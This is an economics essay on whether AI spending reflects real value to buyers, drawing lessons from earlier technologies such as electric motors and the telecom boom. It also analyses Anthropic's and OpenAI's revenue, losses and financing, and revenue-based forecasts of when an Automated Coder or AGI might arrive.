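Byrne and colleagues accept that smartphones, Google and Facebook are very valuable to their users. People get most of that value in their own time, as they do from television or a game of football, and GDP isn't meant to include it. Smartphones spread rapidly while growth in output per hour slowed, so rapid adoption was not a sign of faster productivity growth. The slowdown doesn't show that smartphones were useless at work, since growth might have been even lower without them.

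### Telecoms around 2000

Telecom companies justified heavy investment in the late 1990s by saying that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. The mathematician Odlyzko, then at AT&T, checked the claim in *Internet growth*. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or about 17-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Spread over 500 million users, that traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

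Traffic was actually doubling about once a year and had grown at the faster rate only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. In a 2010 message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko recalled that the US Commerce Department had repeated a version of the claim in 1998 and credited it to UUNET, a large network company. He explained in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic.

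Investors also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to all long-distance communication. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the internet used only a tenth of long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. The last column of the table shows what his growth rates imply after four years.

| | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
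|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private business lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies laid five times as much fibre and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic. *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* (Odlyzko) reports that one transatlantic cable that had cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million.

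Customers hardly changed their behaviour during the telecom collapse. Traffic on the main US networks grew about sevenfold between December 2000 and December 2003. American telecom companies' revenue from services rose from $190 billion in 1995 to $302 billion in 2001, then fell by less than 3 percent in 2002. The collapse hit equipment makers and the investors who had paid for excess capacity. National productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, so investors' heavy losses did not mean that the technology had failed its users. Similarly, many investors in British railways lost money in the crash of the late 1840s, but railway traffic and revenue grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900.

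Odlyzko also found that the volume of data was a poor measure of its value. Phone companies earned about $3,000 per megabyte from text messages, compared with about 2.5 cents from home broadband. Measuring the industry by traffic would have given text messages almost no weight. Token counts can misrepresent the value of AI use in the same way.

### What separates the cases

| | Adoption or use | US productivity | Delay |
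|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | From under 5% of factory power in 1899 to half by about 1920 | Manufacturing TFP growth rose by 5 points in the 1920s | About 40 years from the first power stations |
| Computers | From a quarter of workers in 1987 to half in the 1990s | Growth rose from 1.5% to 2.8% a year | 14 years from the IBM PC |
| Smartphones and social media | Home broadband rose from 12% to 80% of people, 2004–15 | Growth fell from 2.8% to 1.3% a year | No acceleration by 2015 |
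| Telecoms | Internet traffic doubled every year | Growth stayed high until about 2004 | None; the boom had already begun |

These technologies differ most clearly in whether people used them mainly to produce things for sale. Firms bought motors to run factories, and they used computers to manage stock, orders and accounts. People used smartphones and social media largely in their free time.

The share of costs that a technology affects also matters. As a rough rule:

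saving in total costs = share of costs affected × average saving on those costs

How much a technology lowers a firm's total costs depends on the share of costs it affects and the percentage it saves on them, and the seller's revenue doesn't measure either. A 20 percent saving lowers total costs by 0.2 percent if it applies to 1 percent of them, and by 6 percent if it applies to 30 percent. An electric motor attached to an old drive shaft affected little more than the power bill, but a factory designed around motors also saved on construction, handling and repairs.

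The telecoms case differs from the others mainly in how much suppliers spent ahead of demand. Supplier spending is therefore a much worse guide to a technology's value than user spending.

### Where AI fits

AI's revenue looks more like the computer's than the smartphone's, because businesses provide most of Anthropic's sales and programming is one of their main uses for AI. User counts, such as OpenAI's billion users, are closer to the smartphone's because they include many people who use AI only at home or for free. Business spending should therefore predict productivity better than the number of users.

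American spending on generative AI was about 0.3 percent of GDP in May 2026. Computers accounted for more than four times that share, 1.4 percent of business income, in the early 1990s, when they were adding about 0.24 percentage points a year to growth. However, AI spending is growing many times faster than the stock of computers was. AI could also affect a large share of costs, since wages and other pay make up 53 percent of business income, but so far workers use generative AI for only about 6 percent of their hours.

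Most firms have not reorganized much around AI. More than half of those that use it do so in three or fewer business functions, which is more like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft than building a new factory around electricity. Brynjolfsson estimates from past technologies that firms spend $9 or $10 on training and redesign for every $1 on equipment and software (reported in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). At that ratio, the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed would be making hidden investments worth over 2 percent of revenue, enough to produce a noticeable J-curve in productivity. But nobody has shown that firms are spending that much.

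Redesign could be quicker with AI than with motors because it rarely requires a new building. But David suggested it might be slower with computers, because a firm's data and procedures don't wear out and need rebuilding as old factories do, so managers can put off changing them indefinitely. The same reason applies to AI.

### How far four cases can carry the argument

These four cases are useful for identifying mechanisms but not for estimating how often fast adoption leads to productivity growth. Economists discuss them because they are famous, and a fair test would also include technologies that sold well but that few people now remember. The cases also overlap, since the telecoms boom was part of the computer boom and both appear in the same productivity figures. Even if the four were independent and randomly chosen, two clear successes out of four would be consistent with a true success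 rate from about 7 to 93 percent.

The delays also depend too much on the chosen starting point to be useful for predicting when AI might cause a productivity boom. The computer's delay was 8, 14 or about 25 years, depending on whether the count starts with Solow's remark, the IBM PC or the microprocessor. And unlike the four earlier technologies, a sufficiently capable AI could take over whole jobs that depend on reading, writing and reasoning.

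Four years after each of the first power stations, the IBM PC and the iPhone appeared, national productivity statistics showed no boom that anyone could credit to the new technology. Weak productivity figures four years after ChatGPT therefore do little to show which of these technologies AI will resemble.

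## Whether AI spending reflects value to buyers or enthusiasm

National statistics do not yet show whether AI is worth its cost, so many people judge its value by what customers do. A firm that buys AI presumably expects a benefit worth at least the price. If it buys more after seeing the results, the benefit was probably real, and thousands of firms have now done so.

This argument from payment assumes that buyers spend their own money, pay the full cost and can judge what they get. It becomes weaker in five situations:

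- A firm is spending a trial budget and hasn't yet judged the results.
- Managers buy because they fear falling behind competitors.
- Employers reward staff for using more tokens, so staff use tokens they don't need.
- Investors cover part of the cost, so customers pay less than the service costs to provide.
- The customer's money comes from its own supplier.

AI could still be very useful in all five, but its sales would be weaker evidence of that.

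### Do customers come back?

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's figure at about 900 percent in September 2026, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as a group. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures are comparable, roughly three-quarters of its revenue (9 ÷ 12) came from customers who already had some experience with the product.

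Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that most of those customers started small. A firm that spent $10,000 on a test in 2025 and $90,000 in 2026 has a net retention rate of 900 percent, but even the $90,000 may be an experiment. Net retention also doesn't show how many customers left. Suppose ten customers each spend $100 in the first year. In the second year, five leave, four still spend $100 and one spends $8,600. Net retention is again 900 percent.

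Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and usage fees made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion in future purchases, about two months of sales at October's run rate.

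When customers can stop spending at any time, their spending is good evidence that they are satisfied, but a poor predictor of next year's sales. Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to minimum spending for several years. Such contracts make revenue steadier, but they also make it weaker evidence that customers are still satisfied.

### Trial budgets, fear and token targets

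AI is still a tiny expense for most large companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 percent of these customers' total expenses. At that rate, a company with expenses of $20 billion a year would spend less than $20 million on Anthropic, and it could waste all of that without much effect on its profits.

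Trial budgets are a less convincing explanation for the biggest accounts, because finance departments are likely to ask what the company gets for such large sums. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million.

Fear of falling behind is harder to measure, because managers who buy AI out of fear will usually give another reason. Such fear would help explain why most firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI although few executives had seen any effect on productivity. But some of those firms may have been investing for gains they expected later.

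Fear of losing customers can also be a sound reason to buy AI. If an insurer's competitors use AI to settle claims within a day, the insurer may need similar tools just to keep its customers, in which case the purchase is worth the price to that insurer.

Employers' targets for token use can produce revenue for AI companies without benefiting the buyer. An employer that cannot easily measure what its staff achieve with AI may instead measure how many tokens they use. Staff can then look productive by giving agents trivial tasks or having them redo finished work.

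The effect on an AI company's sales depends on how much of its business comes from such employers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, interviewed in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel and Patel, 2026), mentioned a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as a tenth of Anthropic's business. If a customer of that size had doubled its use because of a token target, Anthropic's revenue would be about 5 percent higher than without the target. Token targets could explain most of a twelvefold rise only if nearly all large customers had them and the targets raised use many times over.

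### Dependence on a few customers

Two customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each, according to McEachran (2026) in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic did not name them, but 程 (2026) reports in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that some investors guessed they were Cursor and Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Both products also offer models from Anthropic's rivals.

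If the guess is right, these two payments are by themselves weak evidence of value to users, because Cursor and Copilot buy Claude to resell it inside their own products. Programmers who pay the full cost of such a tool presumably find it useful. But if a start-up sells the tool at a loss to win customers, its investors are covering part of what it pays Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue has since become less concentrated. No customer provided more than 10 percent of it in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest provided about 25 percent over that period and 21 percent in the third quarter. The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year provided 74 percent of revenue, so one firm's mistake or unusual policy can no longer explain much of the total. Many firms could still make the same mistake at once, because their managers read the same news and hear from the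 same consultants.

Some of the revenue comes from customers who are studying Claude rather than using it for ordinary work. Fried reports that outside experts suspect much of the 5 to 7 percent of revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules came from distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The buyer may gain a lot, but its spending doesn't show that AI helps anyone else work.

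### Do customers pay what AI costs?

The answer depends on which costs are included. The serving margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing used to answer customers' requests. Operating profit also subtracts research, salaries, sales and other running costs. In the table, the first two costs are Kahn's figures, and the operating loss is calculated from Sacra's.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | |
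|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | −$2.4 billion |
| Research and development | −$9.7 billion |
| Other operating costs | −$4.9 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion |

The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay, although Kahn describes it as computing costs alone. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent only $8.9 billion on all its computing in those six months.

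Revenue was $16.3 billion and serving costs were $2.4 billion, a serving margin of about 85 percent. If the cost figure excludes cloud providers' cut, the margin was closer to 77 percent. Either way, customers on average paid several times what it cost to run the models for them. Some heavy users on flat-fee subscriptions may cost more to serve than they pay, but subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of revenue.

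Patel said that OpenAI lost money on each query when it ran GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips. He estimates that computing power now costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt used to serve customers. Morningstar likewise estimates that American AI revenue in 2025 amply covered the cost of running models, but not the cost of developing them.

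AI labs have to keep developing new models. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A lab that stopped would look very profitable for a few months but could then lose many of its customers.

Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that, including development costs, Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Those rates were more than twice Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI's figure comes from revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from leaked accounts.

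Anthropic's and OpenAI's results had diverged by the third quarter of 2026. The table combines Sacra's figures for Anthropic with 金融界's figures for OpenAI, from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2025 | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
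| Result after stock pay and other excluded costs | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue after those costs | $0.03 | about $1.35 |

"Adjusted" results leave out some costs. Both companies exclude the shares they give to staff as pay, which cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the quarter. Anthropic also excludes charitable contributions, about $2 billion of which went to matching donations. With stock pay included, as it is in the audited 2025 loss, OpenAI's loss per dollar fell from $1.60 to about $1.35, a smaller improvement than the fall to $1.09 in the adjusted results.

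Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but then returned to a loss, mainly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

Anthropic's net loss is much larger but is weak evidence about its customers. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts it at $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of that to changes in the value of financial instruments, such as notes that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the company records the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026.

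Anthropic would have needed to raise its third-quarter prices by about 3 percent to cover all its operating costs, and OpenAI by about 135 percent, if customers had kept buying the same amount. But customers would buy less at higher prices. Based on Exponential View's estimate of how use responds to price, doubling prices would cut use by more than half, so revenue would fall.

OpenAI has been cutting prices to win business customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the company's renewed momentum partly to these cuts. Its revenue therefore shows that customers value its products at current prices, but not whether they would pay enough to cover the company's costs. Some of those costs are for future products, and future customers may cover them.

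### When suppliers fund their customers

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the company's products. For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab spends it on computing from a cloud provider, which spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $6 billion even if no household or business has bought any more AI.

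Such links are common in the AI industry. Bernstein and Cummings show that OpenAI and Anthropic have both received large sums from Nvidia and the big cloud companies. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google owns part of Anthropic, competes with it and has a contract to sell it at least $121.3 billion of computing.

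These deals inflate chip and cloud sales more than the labs' revenue. When Nvidia invests in a lab, a law firm that subscribes to the lab's product still pays with its own money, though the investment may help the lab charge less. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers that are also its investors, but most of that money comes from outside customers. For products such as Copilot, however, the cloud company itself buys the model.

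Circular financing matters less if a lab can pay its suppliers without investors' money. Anthropic's positive cash flow suggests that it could do so in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. OpenAI's customers covered only about half of its costs in the third quarter, even before counting stock compensation. Operating losses can differ from cash outflows, but a loss of that size means OpenAI still depends on outside funding.

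Anthropic may also need to raise money from investors again. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure over the coming years, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months from September 2026, which equals more than 85 percent of its October run rate. Bernstein and Cummings warn that if the labs lost customers to much cheaper open models, cloud companies' sales would fall, and so would the value of their stakes in the labs.

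### Spending caps and cheaper models

Bernstein and Cummings cite reports from 2026 that companies are cutting back on AI spending and that large firms such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open models. Bernstein and Cummings take this as a sign that businesses doubt the return on large AI budgets.

A spending cap can also make AI more worthwhile to the buyer. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on AI, with $600,000 going to tasks that return $3 per dollar and $400,000 to tasks that return 50 cents per dollar. The firm then caps its budget at $600,000 and drops the tasks that lose money.

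| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Benefit | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Net gain | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |

The AI supplier loses 40 percent of its revenue from this customer, but the customer's net gain rises by 20 percent. The cap shows that some of the earlier spending was wasteful and that the firm now checks what it gets for its money. The remaining $600,000 of spending is therefore better evidence of value than the original $1 million.

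Switching to an open model also makes revenue a poorer measure of value. A company that gets the same work done at a tenth of the price benefits, while its former supplier loses nearly all the revenue. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If many customers do the same, the labs' revenue could stagnate while the benefit to users keeps growing.

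Caps and switching have not yet stopped the labs' revenue from growing. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue rose 47 percent at Anthropic and nearly 50 percent at OpenAI. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same use at the old prices, its revenue would have grown about 52 percent.

### How much revenue the investment requires

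Even if AI is worth its price to buyers, they may not buy enough to repay investors. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the big cloud companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their spending on AI infrastructure. They also discuss a comparison of several such estimates by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which companies need to add $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of yearly AI revenue by 2030.

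Such estimates treat data centers somewhat like a house bought with a mortgage. The analyst adds up the planned investment and works out the yearly payment that would repay it, with a return, before the equipment wears out. Revenue has to be higher than that payment because companies must also pay for electricity, staff and tax:

required revenue = investment × repayment rate ÷ share of revenue left after running costs and tax

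The repayment rate is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), where *r* is the required return and *n* is the useful life in years. It is about 0.23 for a 10 percent return over six years. If companies invest $6 trillion and keep half of their revenue after running costs and tax, they need annual revenue of $6 trillion × 0.23 ÷ 0.5, or about $2.8 trillion. These inputs are invented, and each row of the table changes one of them.

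| Change to the example | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $2.8 trillion |
| Equipment lasts 4 years | $3.8 trillion |
| Equipment lasts 10 years | $2.0 trillion |
| Investors require 5% | $2.4 trillion |
| Investors require 15% | $3.2 trillion |
| Companies keep 30% of revenue | $4.6 trillion |
| Companies keep 70% of revenue | $2.0 trillion |
| Companies invest $3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

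Bernstein and Cummings call their own work speculative because it requires judgments about discount rates, depreciation, taxes and future revenue. Reasonable people could disagree about all of these inputs, and their different choices would produce a far wider range of results than the published estimates cover. Analysts may therefore agree closely only because they made similar assumptions.

They say the required amount is five or six times what companies now earn from AI, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion. That is nearly three times the $175 billion a year that Exponential View estimates final customers were paying in mid-2026. The larger figure probably includes payments between AI companies or other revenue that Exponential View leaves out. Spending by final customers would have to grow about 15- to 18-fold from $175 billion to add the full $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion.

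To get there by the end of 2030, customer spending would have to grow 80 to 90 percent a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that even from August to October 2026, at an annualized pace of 2.4-fold. But spending would have to keep growing 80 to 90 percent a year for more than four years, and growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. Fried cites an estimate that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. AI companies would need up to twice that, so customers would have to pay for much of it from other budgets, such as wages.

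### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that the losses of 2025 were investments in models that now earn money. By Patel's figures, a lab can spend $10 on serving customers, take in $50 and put the rest into training a better model. His account fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. In August he thought that OpenAI might also become profitable during the third quarter, but its adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

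They also argue that customers gain far more than they pay. Patel cites the trading firm Jane Street, which he says earns much more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns from selling them, and Meta, which can use AI models to improve its advertising. Both firms can measure how much money a small improvement earns, so they can tell better than most buyers whether AI is worth its price. But Patel gives no figures for their gains, and few other firms can turn a slightly better program into profit so directly.

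Companies spend a small share of their budgets on AI, which supports the case for further growth. Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who reacted to Anthropic's filing by saying, "We are so early." Anthropic says knowledge workers produce more than $40 trillion of economic value each year. AI companies could reach the required $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion by earning 6 to 7.5 percent of that.

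Lorica doubts that early demand for AI is a good guide to later demand. Software developers have been unusually keen buyers of it. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may want so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. But an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't receive more of them. If most office work is like claims processing, spending on AI outside programming may grow much more slowly.

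Optimists also point out that companies can cancel some planned investment if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, allows either side to withdraw with 90 days' notice. But according to 程, an earlier version of the filing listed $518 billion of commitments, 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel. Other companies might rent unwanted data centers to run open models, which Patel says is profitable at current computing prices. Those prices would probably fall, however, if the labs stopped competing for capacity.

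Even Patel does not think the labs can yet pay for the whole expansion. He expects their revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when investment across the industry may be about $2 trillion. Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but too late to justify current investment. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon AI will earn enough than about whether it is useful. Timing matters because, at a 10 percent required return, $1 of profit earned five years from now is worth 62 cents today.

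### How users can gain while investors lose

In a financial bubble, investors pay more for assets than the profits will justify. Morningstar argues that whether AI is in a bubble is a separate question from whether it has a lasting economic effect, since railroads and the internet raised long-run productivity even though many investors lost money.

Suppose investors spend $1 billion on a data center that lasts five years. They expect to earn $300 million a year after running costs but receive only $120 million, so they get back $600 million and lose $400 million. Customers value the services at $240 million a year more than they pay for them, so over five years they gain $1.2 billion, three times what the investors lose. If competition then forces prices down further, customers gain more at the investors' expense.

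Conversely, if firms buy AI mainly to take customers from one another, AI companies and their investors may profit while the firms as a group gain nothing. Share prices and AI companies' profits are therefore poor measures of value to users, whether they rise or fall.

### Telling value from hype

Better evidence would come from cases where buyers no longer have reasons to buy carelessly. The table shows the results to expect in those cases if most spending reflects value and if most reflects enthusiasm.

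| Event | If buyers gain | If enthusiasm drives spending |
|---|---|---|
| An employer drops its token target | Use falls slightly | Use falls sharply |
| A firm caps its AI budget | It cuts minor tasks and later raises the cap | Spending falls and nobody asks for it back |
| Labs raise prices to cover all their costs | Most business customers keep buying | Many leave or return to older methods |
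| Investors stop funding start-ups | Profitable firms keep buying | AI revenue falls with the funding |
| Customers finish their trials | Most renew, including small buyers | A few expand and many leave |

A customer who leaves one lab for a cheaper model may value AI as much as before, so total use is better evidence of value than one company's sales. Firms also cut useful spending in a recession, so a drop in AI spending then would not necessarily mean that buyers found AI less useful.

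Researchers could test more directly whether AI spending reflects value by matching firms' AI payments to their output. Suppose two similar groups of software companies spend the same amount on AI one year, and a new discount leads one group to triple its spending the next. If AI is worth its price, that group should release more software, or need fewer hours for the same amount, and the gain should exceed the extra spending. If its output and other costs still match the other group's, the extra spending reflects enthusiasm, or at best an investment that has not yet paid off.

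## What revenue growth says about AI capability and timelines

Some forecasters use AI revenue to estimate how soon far more capable AI will exist. They reason that AI able to do most human work would earn a large share of the world's income, so they extrapolate revenue growth to get a rough date for its arrival. Sceptics take the same figures as a sign that current models can do only a small part of what workers do, since AI companies still earn very little compared with what employers pay in wages.

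Both sides often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. AGI would become transformative once firms used it widely, and forecasters disagree about how long that would take.

### Extending the curve

The simplest method assumes that revenue keeps multiplying by the same factor every year:

years to target = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

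The December 2025 *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes an example that extrapolates revenue at the leading AI companies from about $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which takes 6.0 years at that pace, so it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

The forecasters who built the model admit there is "something silly" about this, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. They still give the result some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

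The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. Using OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at the start of 2026, about $30 billion, as the starting figure brings the date forward by only three or four months. Growth of 3 times a year instead of 4.1 would delay it by 21 months.

You and Bye repeated the exercise in August 2026, when the two labs were earning about $100 billion a year. Tripling every year is close to growing tenfold every two years, so revenue would reach $100 trillion in six years. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy. On the same trend, the top labs would match the largest technology companies within one or two years.

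So far, revenue has exceeded the December 2025 example. Growth of 4.1 times a year from $30 billion would have brought it to about $97 billion by the end of October 2026, but it was actually $131 billion, even after a slow summer.

Anthropic plans its spending for less revenue than its past growth rate would predict. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But a lab has to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, so it planned for hundreds of billions instead.

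### What happens if growth slows

You and Bye think an industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would be large enough to affect the world dramatically. The table shows how long revenue would take to grow from $130 billion at the end of October 2026 to that level and two others. The fourth row follows the path that You and Bye describe for a maturing industry.

| Yearly growth | To $1 trillion | To $10 trillion | To $100 trillion |
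|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 2.4 times, the pace of August to October 2026 | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 2 times | 2.9 years | 6.3 years | 9.6 years |
| 3 times, then 2 times, then 1.5 times, then 25% a year | 2.6 years | 12.6 years | 22.9 years |
| 3 times at first, with the growth rate falling by a third each year | 2.1 years | Never | Never |

In the last row, growth falls from 200 percent in the first year to 133 percent in the next, then 89 percent, and so on. Revenue levels off at about $8 trillion.

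The three paths that begin with a tripling all reach $390 billion after one year, and after two years they range only from $780 billion to $1.17 trillion. Another year of tripling would therefore be consistent with both a takeover of the whole economy in the early 2030s and an industry that never reaches $10 trillion.

The right revenue target is also unclear, as the model's builders point out. If AI did all of the $40 trillion of yearly knowledge work that Anthropic cites at half the cost, AI companies would earn about $20 trillion. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth, they would earn $4 trillion for the same work. If revenue triples every year, it will reach $4 trillion in 3.1 years and $20 trillion in 4.6. A forecaster who waits for AI revenue to match the world economy could therefore miss the arrival of AGI.

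### Tying revenue to capability instead of time

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the December 2025 model, has since tried a more careful method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. They define an Automated Coder as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

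Their revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Looking back, the AI Futures Project found that the leading lab's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters extend this curve and guess how much the leading lab will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Their forecast for the Automated Coder is the date when the curve reaches that revenue.

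Suppose, for illustration, that an Automated Coder arrives when the leading lab has revenue of $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, so revenue would have to grow about 15-fold, which corresponds to an 18-point rise in the index. The index was rising by 15 points a year, so this would take about 14 months. If the right target were $5 trillion, it would take about 23 months. While revenue grows this fast, even a fivefold error in the target moves the date by less than a year. If revenue only doubled each year, the same error would move the date by more than two years.

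The formula improves on a simple extrapolation in time because it doesn't require capability to grow steadily. If a shortage of data centers halved progress to 7.5 points a year, the formula would predict revenue growth of about 3.2 times a year instead of 10. It works less well for faster progress, because at 30 points a year it predicts hundredfold growth, and no sales department or customer could move that quickly.

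The curve also leaves out causes of revenue growth other than capability. The forecasters mention the share of computing power a lab uses to serve customers and the profit margin on that service. These mattered a great deal at Anthropic, whose revenue per dollar spent on computing rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Part of the past tenfold growth per 15 points therefore probably came from a source that cannot keep growing at that rate. The forecasters tried to allow for this by assuming that revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, instead of the tenfold growth the fit implies.

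Even an estimate of 5 to 7 times growth a year was too high for the following three months. At that rate, Anthropic would have gone from $65 billion to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion.

The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs, and revenue was never their preferred method. An Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a lab's programmers, would have to speed up coding enormously, so the uplift it implies is easier to estimate than the revenue. They also consider task length a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. The main weakness of task length is that nobody knows what length an Automated Coder would need, but they do not think the required revenue is easier to estimate.

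In his version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain over no AI (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those assumptions, the gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and would take 21 months, until May 2028. His starting estimate of 2 is a compromise between an average of 4 from an internal survey at Anthropic and a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR experiment. METR thought its own result was too low because keen AI users were less willing to take part.

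Forecasts based on uplift, task length and revenue all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weak support, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Their final forecasts still differed widely. Assuming development went as fast as technically possible, Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030.

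By November, the main forecasts no longer used revenue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) list six ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, and none relies on revenue. Their dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest reason they changed their minds was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

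The most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November. If METR's estimate is right, all three methods missed an important change inside the lab, even though they agreed with one another. Revenue could not have revealed the change, because Anthropic does not sell the work Claude does on Anthropic's own research.

### What human-level AI would earn

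In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used revenue to argue that AI was much less capable than its admirers thought. Employers pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year. Adopting AI that could do the same work would be easier than hiring a person, so firms would spend trillions on it. AI companies earned only a tiny fraction of that, so Patel concluded that their models must be far less capable than human workers.

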